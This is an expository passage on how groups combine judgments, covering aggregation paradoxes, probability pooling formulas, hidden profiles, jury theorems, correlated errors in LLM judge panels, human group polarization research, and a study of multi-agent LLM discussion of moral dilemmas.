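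The result then depends on which questions the group settles first. If it starts with output per worker and employment, GDP comes to 2,756 billion. If it starts with output per worker and GDP, GDP stays at 2,900 billion but employment rises to 27.4 million. If it starts with employment and GDP, output per worker rises to about 111,500 euros. All three answers satisfy the equation. Dietrich and List see no difficulty where some variables clearly depend on others, but they warn that in a complex system such as an economy or the climate, it may be unclear which variables to settle first. List and Pettit make a similar point about reasons, noting that one member may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion.

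The case for independence seems weaker for AI agents than for people. Agents without a stake in the outcome have less reason to vote strategically, although a designer may give an agent such a reason by instructing it to argue for one side. A designer can also fix the order of the questions before any agent answers, so that nobody can choose the order that gives the result they want, but this doesn't make the fixed order correct.

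Reinforcement monotonicity excludes averaging. If half the members estimate 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15, and it moves if one member switches from 10 to 15. That seems a poor reason to reject averages, and giving up the condition does help in some cases. When one quantity is the sum of others, such as total cost and its components, averages always add up. They fail for products, as the GDP example shows. (The condition also excludes the rule that accepts a claim when an odd number of members do, which is a better advertisement for it.)

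### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems show that no rule of a certain kind can guarantee consistent answers for every profile. They don't establish how often the profiles that produce inconsistency arise, so a majority vote may still give consistent answers in a particular case, or in nearly all cases. List and Pettit call the demand that a rule work for every profile "scarcely contestable", but a rule that fails only on profiles that never arise does no harm. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, adds that aggregation is still possible despite impossibility results. Many imperfect rules remain, and they may return different decisions.

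*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) goes further than List's earlier calculations of how often contradictions occur. It allows members to have different and related tendencies, adds independent random variation to each member's answers, and finds the highest and lowest probability of a contradiction. Under mild conditions, as the group size n grows, each of these probabilities is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed level. As in List's calculations, the outcome in large groups depends mainly on whether the members' tendencies point to consistent or contradictory majorities.

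Liu and Xia say real data is scarce because courts and similar groups make such decisions rarely and in private. AI panels can answer the same checklist thousands of times and record every vote, so their operators could count how often the majority answers contradict each other. A program could also check each new set of votes and use a different procedure only when the majority answers conflict.

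### Can discussion bring views into line?

A group can also try to avoid the combinations of individual views that produce inconsistent answers. One way is for members to agree more, so that the same majority accepts all the premises and the conclusion. List and Pettit mention deliberation as a possible way to reach such agreement but leave open whether it works.

Members don't actually have to agree on the answers. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that it is enough if they can stand in a line such that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. He calls this unidimensional alignment. For example, reviewers might differ only in how strict they are:

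| | Anonymised? | Consent covers the use? | Recipient authorised? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | No | No | No | No |
| Moderate reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lenient reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are the same as the moderate reviewer's. This always happens in an odd-sized group with aligned views, because whichever side wins a vote must include the member in the middle. The group's judgment set is therefore consistent, and at least one member endorses all of it before any discussion. Groups without aligned views may also get consistent results.

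The original hospital reviewers can't form such a line. Each is the only one to deny a particular condition, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. The economic experts come closer. In the order 2, 3, 1, their estimates of output per worker rise and their estimates of employment fall, but their GDP estimates fall and then rise. Among AI panels, copies of one model given stricter or looser instructions might well line up. Specialists in privacy, consent and security are less likely to, because each is strict about something different.

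List suggests that views may align when members agree on what their disagreement is about, for instance if they all see the issue as a choice between caution and openness. Discussion could help them reach that agreement even if nobody changes sides, but it could also leave individual members with inconsistent beliefs. In the model in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014), agents update linked beliefs by averaging them with other agents' beliefs, and can end up with an inconsistent set.

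Suppose each reviewer in the hospital case reads the others' answers and defers to the majority on every condition. All three now accept all three conditions. If they still oppose the release, each holds the contradictory views that only the group held before. If they reason from their new answers, they all endorse a release that none of them favoured at the start. To refuse the release consistently, each must reject at least one condition. Discussion can therefore restore consistency, but the agents must themselves choose whether to keep the premises or their original conclusion. Whether they choose well depends on what they have learned from one another, and in this example they have learned only how the others voted.

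## Pooling evidence and estimates: when a group should go beyond its members

A group's answer can be sound even if no member gave it. If one agent estimates a quantity at 10 and another at 20, the average is 15, which neither gave. Suppose the true value is 16. The agents' squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26, while the squared error of 15 is 1. The squared error of an average equals the members' mean squared error minus the mean squared distance between their estimates and the average, which here is 26 − 25. So whenever members disagree, their average can be expected to do better than a member picked at random. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) show in *Opinion Pooling* that no other way of combining estimates guarantees this.

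The average can still do worse than the better members. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three people guess the weight of a prize marrow at 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. The average guess, 95.7, is further from the truth than two of the three.

Francis Galton published the best-known case of a successful group estimate in 1907. Around 800 people at an English agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.75%. Dietrich and List note in their 2026 paper that the average individual error was far greater. In an odd-sized group, the median estimate of a single quantity is always some member's own estimate, so it goes beyond the members less often than the average does. A few visitors could also have guessed a million pounds without changing the median, but they would have greatly raised the average. The average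 also depends on the scale used. Estimates of 10 and 1,000 average 505, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100.

Neither the average nor the median ever leaves the range of the members' estimates. With probabilities, the right answer sometimes lies outside that range.

### Three formulas for pooling probabilities

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three ways of turning members' probabilities into a group probability. Linear pooling takes a weighted average:

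P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Here P₁(A) is the probability that member 1 gives to claim A, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are zero or more and add up to 1. The other two formulas work on a list of possible states of the world, of which exactly one is real. Geometric pooling raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results:

P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

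The number c rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Multiplicative pooling counts every member in full and then corrects for what they all believed at the start:

P(s) = c × P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s) ÷ p(s)ⁿ⁻¹

Here p is the shared prior, meaning the probability that every member gave to the state before seeing any private evidence. Each member's probability already includes the prior, so the product includes it n times, and the division removes all but one copy. With an even prior and equal weights, the formulas give these results:

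| Members' probabilities | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The figure of 0.84 comes from multiplying odds. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, so an agent that starts at even odds and ends at 0.7 must have found evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If a second agent has found separate evidence of the same strength, multiplying by 7/3 again gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. A third such agent brings the odds to 343 to 27, or about 93%. Each agent was right to say 70% on its own evidence, but the group has more evidence than any of them.

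If the agents all read the same evidence in the same way, the answer stays at 70% however many there are, because combining their opinions adds no evidence. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when members share all their evidence, and multiplicative pooling when each has private evidence on top of a common background. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a good use of evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a multiplicative method that, for opinions about objective chance, effectively adds another person's evidence to one's own.

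Many cases fall between fully shared and fully separate evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. The philosopher David Christensen argued that this should make the doctor more confident. Even if both doctors read the same notes, each has checked the other's reasoning, and two people are less likely to make the same mistake than one person is to make it alone. But multiplying their odds from an even prior would give 99.9%, which only fully separate evidence could justify. Dietrich and List say that evidence shared by only some members requires a more complicated formula, and that multiplication also fails when private evidence is correlated.

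### When the group should accept what every member rejects

When members of a group hold different pieces of evidence, the combined evidence can support a conclusion that every member thinks is false. Suppose two agents investigate whether an intruder has broken into a server, and both start with a probability of 10%. One finds an odd entry in the login records and the other finds unusual network traffic. Each clue is six times as likely if there was a break-in as if there wasn't, and the clues are otherwise unrelated. Each agent's odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or 40%, so both would answer no if asked whether there was a break-in. Together, the clues raise the odds to 36:9, so the group should be 80% confident that there was one.

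A majority vote would return "no" and an average would return 40%. The better answer is 80%, which both agents would have rejected before they spoke. Either agent would reach it after learning the other's clue.

In the hospital's dataset release, the group also accepts what every member rejects, but sharing evidence there could give the group more reason to refuse the release. Suppose the reviewer who denied that the data were anonymised had found patients' names in the file. If that reviewer told the others, they would presumably deny it too.

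Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that if a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. This might seem to count against the 80% answer, since each agent in the server case would expect 40% to be more accurate. But each forms that expectation before learning what the other found. Elkin and Pettigrew apply the theorem where every member must be able to stand behind the group's stated view, for example when someone summarises a scholarly debate, whereas a group investigating a break-in has a different aim.

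### What each formula keeps and loses

The three formulas have different properties, leaving aside weights that give one member total control.

| Property | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all members hold the same probabilities, the group adopts them | Yes | Yes | No |
| The group's probability for a claim depends only on members' probabilities for that claim | Yes | No | No |
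| The group's probability stays within the members' range | Yes | Not always | No |
| Evidence that everyone learns has the same effect before or after pooling | No | Yes | Only if it rules states out entirely |
| Evidence that one member learns before pooling has the same effect as if the group learned it afterwards | No | No | Yes |
| Claims that every member thinks unrelated stay unrelated | No | No | No |

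When there are at least three possible states, only linear formulas have both of the first two properties. A group therefore has more options when it combines probabilities than when it combines yes-or-no answers, for which Dietrich and List note that similar requirements typically allow only dictatorships.

Linear pooling can make claims look related even when every member thinks they are unrelated. Suppose two agents agree that two faults are unrelated, but one gives each fault a probability of 90% and the other gives each 10%. They then give probabilities of 81% and 1% to both faults occurring. The averages are 50% for each fault and 41% for both, but two unrelated faults at 50% would occur together only 25% of the time. Dietrich and List think a group needs to preserve its members' judgments that claims are unrelated only where those judgments reflect how causes work.

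Geometric pooling can produce a probability outside the members' range for no good reason. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50%. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling over the three outcomes raises the chance of no rain to about 51%, but pooling over rain and no rain leaves it at 50%. The increase comes only from splitting rain into heavy and light, not from any new information about whether it will stay dry.

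The properties about evidence matter because, without them, whoever controls when information is disclosed can change the result. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is always a defect in averaging. If one racegoer expected a horse to win yesterday and another didn't, news that it won is a reason to give the first racegoer more weight today, which averaging with fixed weights doesn't allow.

### Hidden profiles

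Sometimes the best answer depends on facts that the members' opinions don't reveal, so no formula applied to those opinions can find it. Suppose three agents must choose between plans A and B, and every advantage counts equally. All three know the same two advantages of plan A. Plan B has three advantages, but each agent knows a different one. Each agent therefore sees two points for A and one for B, although B is better by three points to two. Voting and averaging the agents' scores both pick A. Adding the scores widens A's lead to six points to three, because it counts each of A's advantages three times. The agents can discover that B is better only by telling one another what they know.

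Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and the standard experiments go back to Stasser and Titus (1985). Human groups often miss the best option because they spend more time on information that everyone has than on information that only one member has. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of tracking many facts at once, quiet members who don't reveal what they know, and groups that settle on an early favourite. Earlier research also suggests that people discount facts that go against their first preference and find a fact more persuasive when others confirm it, which nobody else can do when only one member holds the fact.

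In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, 138 groups of three people chose among three candidates for a faculty job. Each participant saw six ratings per candidate, four shared with the whole group and two private. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings across all ten ratings. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate, but it did not know the ratings or the right choice.

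Without a facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With a model as facilitator, they did so in 26 of 46 (56.5%), whether the model wrote to members privately or to the whole group. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since across both versions facilitation multiplied the odds of success by somewhere between 1.3 and 5.6.

Better pooling may explain only part of the gain. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned, on average, 2.3 of the right candidate's six private ratings, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, and the difference from 1.7 could be due to chance, yet they did just as well as groups with a shared one. Both kinds of facilitator also made unanimous votes much more likely, and the researchers counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Some groups may therefore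 have succeeded because they agreed more readily. The participants were people, but AI agents can also lose facts in discussion.

A group may not need to share everything. Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, model a yes-or-no decision in which members reveal evidence only when they disagree with the current majority, because explaining it takes effort. Full disclosure gives the most reliable decision that the group's evidence allows. Partial disclosure leads to the same decision if members speak one at a time and everyone updates after each contribution, provided that three conditions hold:

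- No two members hold the same private evidence.
- At least one member's private evidence is evenly balanced.
- The evidence everyone has at the start is evenly balanced, or at least one member disagrees with the answer it favours.

With plans A and B, the shared evidence favours A and nobody disagrees, so nobody speaks up and the group never discovers B. Ding and Pivato's guarantee also weakens when all dissenters speak at once. It then covers only groups of at most four members whose private evidence isn't evenly balanced, and it needs further conditions. In larger groups, a burst of one-sided evidence can leave everyone stuck on the wrong answer. Multi-agent debate usually has all agents reply in the same round, so a designer who wants agents to reveal what they know might do better to have them speak in turn.

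### Jury theorems

Voting can use what members know even if they never exchange facts. Condorcet proved the basic result, now known as his jury theorem, in the 18th century. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same probability above one half of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and tends to 1. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% of the time in a group of nine.

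Dietrich and List's 2026 paper extends this to medians and to several questions at once. Their Theorem 4 applies when members' judgments are independent and follow the same probabilities, and when each member has less than a 50% chance of guessing too low and less than a 50% chance of guessing too high on every question. The median then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its probability of being exactly right tends to 1. Members needn't be right often. If each is exactly right 10% of the time, too low 45% and too high 45%, the median of 101 members is exactly right about 69% of the time, and the median of 1,001 members more than 99%.

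The true answers are consistent with one another, so the median answers also become consistent as such a group grows. This is compatible with List's finding that large groups can be almost certain to face a dilemma. If members judge each of two true conditions correctly 65% of the time, independently, each member has only a 42% chance of accepting the conclusion that both hold. Theorem 4 doesn't apply here because the members are competent on the conditions but not on the conclusion.

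Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic. Members may have talked to one another, read the same sources or worked under the same conditions, and any of these can push their answers the same way. Another theorem in the paper therefore allows for situations that mislead everybody. It assumes only that members' answers are independent once their common influences are taken into account, and that members tend to be competent. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy generally levels off below 100%.

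For example, suppose a panel's evidence is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. Each member is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, or 62% of the time overall. A majority vote is right 67% of the time with three members and 74% with nine. A panel of any size stays below 80%, because adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

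### How many votes a panel is worth

The nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worth only about two independent votes, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and took its estimate from a formula in survey statistics:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The formula comes from how averaging reduces random error. The average of k independent errors has 1/k the variance of a single error, but if the errors are correlated, the fraction is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

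The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not help much, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the 71.8% its best judge achieved alone, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

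Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, versus an average of 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. By a rougher estimate, the human annotators' answers on the same items were much less correlated, and a panel of ten of them would be worth about 5.8 votes.

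In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) repeated the exercise with seven mostly newer models that judged whether computer code was correct. Their average correlation was 0.28, which by the same formula makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with a different kind of evidence, the result of running some of the code's tests. The number of effective votes hardly changed, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to as much as 85.6%. All of the gain came from cases where the panel had split four to three, since changing one vote can't overturn a larger majority. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so deferring to them would have been more accurate still.

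### Telling new evidence from repetition

If two agents are each 70% confident in a claim and their group is 84% confident, we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the agents combined two pieces of evidence or counted one piece twice. Group polarization, in which discussion moves people further in the direction they already leaned, raises the same question.

The theory suggests a test in which a supervisor lists every fact and argument the agents used, each only once, however many agents cited it. The list leaves out the agents' opinions and how many held them. The supervisor then works out what the list supports, starting from what the agents all believed beforehand. If the list supports the group's conclusion, the group had good reason to go beyond its members. If it supports only what the members thought separately, the group's extra confidence came from double counting.

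In the server case, the list contains two clues and supports 80%. If both agents had read the same login entry, the list would contain one clue and support only 40%. Plan B passes the test with three advantages against two. The hospital's release would probably fail, because the list would include each reviewer's reason for denying a condition but not the votes that overruled that reviewer.

Two items on the list may still share a source, as when two news stories repeat one press release, so the supervisor has to trace each item to its origin. The supervisor could ask an agent that took no part in the discussion to assess the list, but an agent built on the same model may repeat the group's mistakes.

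The test is also too strict when agents have checked one another's reasoning, as the two doctors did, because it gives their agreement no weight. The right weight depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.391, two agents that start from even odds and each reach 70% together support about 77%. Without a measured correlation, a supervisor can't tell where between 70% and 84% the combined probability lies, and for similar models it is safer to stay near 70%.

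## Group polarization in human discussion

When people who lean the same way on a question discuss it together, they often end up leaning further that way. Psychologists call this group polarization. They discovered it through research on risk, which at first seemed to show a narrower effect.

### From the risky shift to polarization

Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at MIT, gave management students problems that involved choosing between a safe option and a risky but more rewarding one. In one problem, an engineer can keep a secure job or join a new company that may fail. The students stated the lowest chance of success at which they would advise taking the risk. They answered first alone, then as groups that had to agree on each answer, and then alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members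 had chosen alone, on average, although many people at the time expected groups to be cautious.

Wallach, Kogan and Bem found the same "risky shift" in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962), using twelve problems of this kind. Members' private answers after the discussion had shifted as much as the joint ones, and the shift was still there two to six weeks later. People who had no discussion didn't shift. In *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences* (1963), Bem, Kogan and Wallach found that groups took more risk even when they could suffer physical pain and lose money.

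Other experiments produced shifts towards caution. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues had people choose between two bets that were worth the same on average, such as a 60% chance of $4 and a 40% chance of $6. Groups were more cautious than individuals at these odds, but tended to take more risk when the chances were 80% and 20%.

Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) showed that the effect wasn't specific to risk. French students privately rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them in small groups until they agreed on a rating, and then rated them privately again. According to Brauer et al. (1995), the students began with positive attitudes to de Gaulle and negative attitudes to Americans, and discussion strengthened both. The risky shift now looked like a special case in which people already leaned towards risk before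 they talked.

### Polarization and choice shift

These experiments measured group polarization and choice shift, which are easy to confuse. Group polarization means that after discussion, members' average view is further in the direction it already leaned. Choice shift means that the group's joint decision differs from the average or median of members' views before discussion.

Suppose five people rate a proposal from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour). Before discussion they privately give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the average and the median are both 2.

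| What happens | Joint decision | Private ratings afterwards | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice shift only | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Polarization only | 2 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 |
| Both, within the starting range | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Both, outside the starting range | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

In the first three rows, every number falls within the range of the members' initial ratings, 0 to 4. A joint decision of 3 matches the rating one member gave before the discussion. The group reaches a rating that no member endorsed beforehand only in the last row, so polarization or choice shift alone does not show that a group reached such a rating.

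### Why groups shift

Psychologists have offered four main explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | Why the group moves | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven stock of arguments | Members know different arguments, most of which favour the side they lean to, and discussion spreads them | No shift if everyone already knows all the arguments, and a reversal if the unshared ones favour the other side |
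| Comparison with others | People like to be at least as far in the approved direction as their peers, and discover that their peers are further along than they thought | A shift when people learn one another's positions, even without hearing any arguments |
| Identification with the group | People move towards what they see as typical of their group, which may be more extreme than its average, especially in contrast with a rival group | The same arguments have more effect when they come from fellow members, and the direction depends on which rival people have in mind |
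| Decision rule | The rule that turns members' views into a joint decision favours one side | A joint decision that shifts while private views stay the same |

A decision rule can shift a group's answer without anyone changing their mind. If five members start at 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0, their average is 2, but a majority vote returns 3. Majority voting also amplifies a slight lean in yes-or-no decisions, by the same arithmetic as Condorcet's jury theorem. But a voting rule can't explain why people's private answers after the vote differed from their initial ones in the experiments on risk, or why they still differed weeks later.

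A group's average position can also shift because a dissenting minority joins the majority, even if nobody ends up more extreme than the majority already was. This doesn't fully explain polarization either, because discussion has made individual positions more extreme in groups where most or all members began on the same side.

The effects of arguments and comparison are hard to separate because people usually hear others' positions and reasons together. Myers (1978) found that showing people others' views, with no discussion, moved them further in the direction they already leaned. This favours comparison, although learning that others hold a stronger view may also prompt people to think of reasons for it. Burnstein and Vinokur (1975) tested this by telling people what others had chosen, then either letting them think about the problem or giving them something else to think about. Only those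 who could think about the problem shifted, which suggests that learning others' positions shifts people's views partly by prompting them to think of arguments. Isenberg (1986) reviewed the experiments and concluded that both processes contribute, with arguments usually having the larger effect.

It also matters who is speaking, which neither of these explanations obviously predicts. Mackie (1986) had students listen to a recorded discussion and found that they moved further towards its position if they believed the speakers belonged to their own group. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) found that groups moved towards caution when compared with a riskier group and towards risk when compared with a more cautious one. All four explanations are compatible, and a single discussion could involve all of them.

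### Juries and punitive damages

The largest experiment on this question concerned punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. For *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) recruited more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and formed more than 500 mock juries of six. Jurors first recorded their own judgments of a case, and the jury then deliberated and returned a verdict. The researchers measured judgments in dollars and on a scale of how severely the defendant should be punished.

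On the rating scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. The juries' dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the median of the amounts their members had chosen before deliberating. Schkade and colleagues called this a "severity shift" and attributed it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one.

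Among juries that awarded punitive damages, 27% chose a figure that matched or exceeded the highest that any member had given before discussion. Only those that exceeded it reached a figure that no member had endorsed beforehand. An earlier draft of the study, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, reports 21% of cases, possibly because it includes juries that awarded nothing.

Both results are choice shifts, meaning differences between a joint verdict and members' earlier judgments. The pattern in the ratings looks like what polarization would produce. The severity shift is different because it is generally upward and doesn't depend on which way the jury leaned.

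Part of the severity shift could come from using the median as a baseline. Suppose six jurors propose $0, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $1 million and $10 million. The median is $250,000, but the average is about $1.9 million, so a jury that averaged its members' figures would show a large severity shift even if no one had persuaded anyone. Averaging can't explain the 27%, though, because an average is below the highest figure unless all the figures are the same.

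The dollar scale itself makes jury awards less predictable. In an earlier study, the same researchers had 899 people in Austin, Texas, judge personal injury cases. When they simulated juries by taking the median of twelve people's answers, the juries agreed closely about how outrageous the defendants' conduct was but not about how much the defendants should pay. The dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and jurors have no standard case that fixes what a given sum means. Deliberation did not even out these differences, and the mock juries' awards were more erratic than the jurors' own figures. Schkade and colleagues suggested having jurors rate severity on a fixed scale and basing the award on that rating, or having judges or officials set the awards.

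Exxon paid for some of this research and had an interest in that conclusion because it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The authors disclosed the support and stated that the analysis was their own. When the US Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008, it declined to rely on mock-jury research of this kind because Exxon had partly funded it. The funding gives more reason to doubt the proposed reform than to doubt the measured shift, which agrees with decades of experiments in which Exxon had no part.

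### Political discussion in Colorado

People often talk about politics with others who already agree with them. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came from either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative.

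Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, add that the liberals came to agree more with one another, as did the conservatives. People's anonymous statements of their own opinions also became more extreme and more alike, so they were probably not just going along with the group in public. They endorsed their new positions, if endorsement is measured by private answers after discussion.

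The study is small. Because all its groups were like-minded, it can't show whether the shift came from discussion itself or from discussion among people who already agree.

### Sunstein's law and its critics

In *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein (2000) concluded from the psychological research that a deliberating group will predictably move towards a more extreme point in the direction its members already leaned. He elsewhere called this the "law of group polarization". He saw it as a problem for theories that expect public discussion to improve political judgment, but also thought that discussion among like-minded people could help those whom a wider debate would silence.

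The main evidence against such a law comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers invite a random sample of the public and randomly assign participants to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, hold moderated discussions and question a panel of experts. They give their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after, and the groups make no joint decision.

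Data from 21 of these polls cover 5,736 people in 372 groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gives 2,601 cases, and the group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall movement was 0.022 towards the middle. The typical person's opinion moved by about 0.2, but these movements mostly cancelled out. Opinions within groups became slightly more alike.

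Some of the slight movement towards the middle may be a statistical artefact. A group whose members happen to give unusually extreme answers on the first questionnaire will tend to give less extreme ones on the second, whatever they discuss. This could hide a little polarization, but probably not the strong, regular kind that Sunstein's law predicts.

Sunstein replies that deliberative polls differ from ordinary discussion in ways that should matter under his explanation. The groups are mixed, so their members bring arguments for both sides. The organisers discourage shows of hands, which makes it harder for members to compare their positions, and the groups don't have to agree on anything. The reply seems right, but it limits the law to certain kinds of discussion. It also leaves open which of these differences matter, because deliberative polls combine them all.

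Two Finnish experiments show that the way a discussion is run can prevent polarization even when everyone starts on the same side. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) gave like-minded groups moderators and balanced information for a discussion of immigration. The groups did not polarize, and those that began with negative views of immigration became more favourable to it. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) compared like-minded groups that talked freely with others that had a moderator and discussion rules. Only the groups that talked freely polarized.

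### Can polarization be rational?

People who hear new, independent reasons for their view should hold it more strongly, so moving further in the direction they already leaned isn't necessarily a mistake.

Whether group polarization is rational in a given case depends on which arguments people hear and how they weigh them. Suppose each of six members knows three arguments for a proposal and two against, all equally strong.

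| What members know and say | Arguments for | Arguments against | Lead for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member before discussion | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All know the same arguments | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All know different arguments and share them all | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| All know different arguments but share only those in favour | 18 | 2 | 16 |

In the third row, the lead grows from 1 to 6 because the members have learned new arguments, so they are right to become more favourable. If they all knew the same arguments already, discussion would give them no new ones, and any further movement would need some other justification. In the last row, each member still knows only two arguments against the proposal because the others did not share theirs. Members who realise that they are hearing only selected arguments can allow for this, but those who take the 18 and the 2 at face value will become far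 too confident.

Repetition can have a similar effect, although it adds no new argument. Brauer et al. found that people's attitudes became more extreme when they expressed them repeatedly during a discussion, and the effect was stronger when they used one another's arguments.

The severity shift is hard to defend as rational. Members of a mock jury all judge the same case, so they have no private facts about it to pool, although they can still point out considerations that others have missed. If deliberation brought juries closer to the right award, one would also expect different juries judging the same case to reach more similar awards, but their awards became more erratic. Schkade and colleagues concede that, without an independent theory of what the awards should be, they can't rule out that the higher awards were better, but they find nothing in their data to support that view.

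Political opinions are harder to assess because there is often no agreed right answer. *Beyond Polarization*, a 2026 study of deliberation, links changes of opinion to people's selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, and suggests that the usual measures of polarization may miss these changes. If one member moves from 1 to 4 because of a good argument and another moves from 4 to 1 because of a different one, the group's average stays the same although both have changed their minds. To judge whether either had a good reason to, a critic would have to look at the arguments themselves.

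## How discussion moves the positions of AI agents

AI agents also change their answers during discussion, but not always in the direction the group first leaned. The model, the instructions and the order of speaking can all matter more than that initial leaning. Most experiments report only averages, which can't show whether a group reached a conclusion that no member endorsed beforehand.

### Accepting harm for the greater good

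In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would benefit more people, such as pushing one person to save five. In one condition, a model working alone rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7. In the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy then rated the action privately.

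The groups were more accepting than models alone. The pooled effect was 0.31 on a log-odds scale, so being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.36. A model with an even chance of rating an action 5 or higher when alone would have about a 58% chance in a group. For personal dilemmas, in which someone harms another person directly, the effect was 0.59, which would raise an even chance to 64%. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many. Effects for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, which shifted significantly only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

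This shift may not be group polarization, because a group that rates an action 3 when a model alone rates it 2 has moved towards the middle of the scale. The result is more like the severity shift in mock juries, which was generally upward whichever way the jury leaned. Keshmirian and colleagues compare averages, so their results can't show whether any group ended above all its members' starting ratings. Only the agents in groups had six rounds to reconsider, so some of the shift may come from the extra rounds of thinking rather than from the other agents.

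Human groups also become more willing to accept this kind of harm. Rokosz and colleagues (2025), whom Keshmirian and colleagues cite, found that people in groups give more weight to consequences, while their respect for moral rules and their reluctance to act stay the same. On the same questionnaire, the models' pooled results shifted significantly only where the beneficial action broke no rule, which fits the human pattern. But GPT-4.1 shifted only where the best outcome required breaking a rule, and groups of Llama 3.3 became more accepting even of choices with the worst outcomes.

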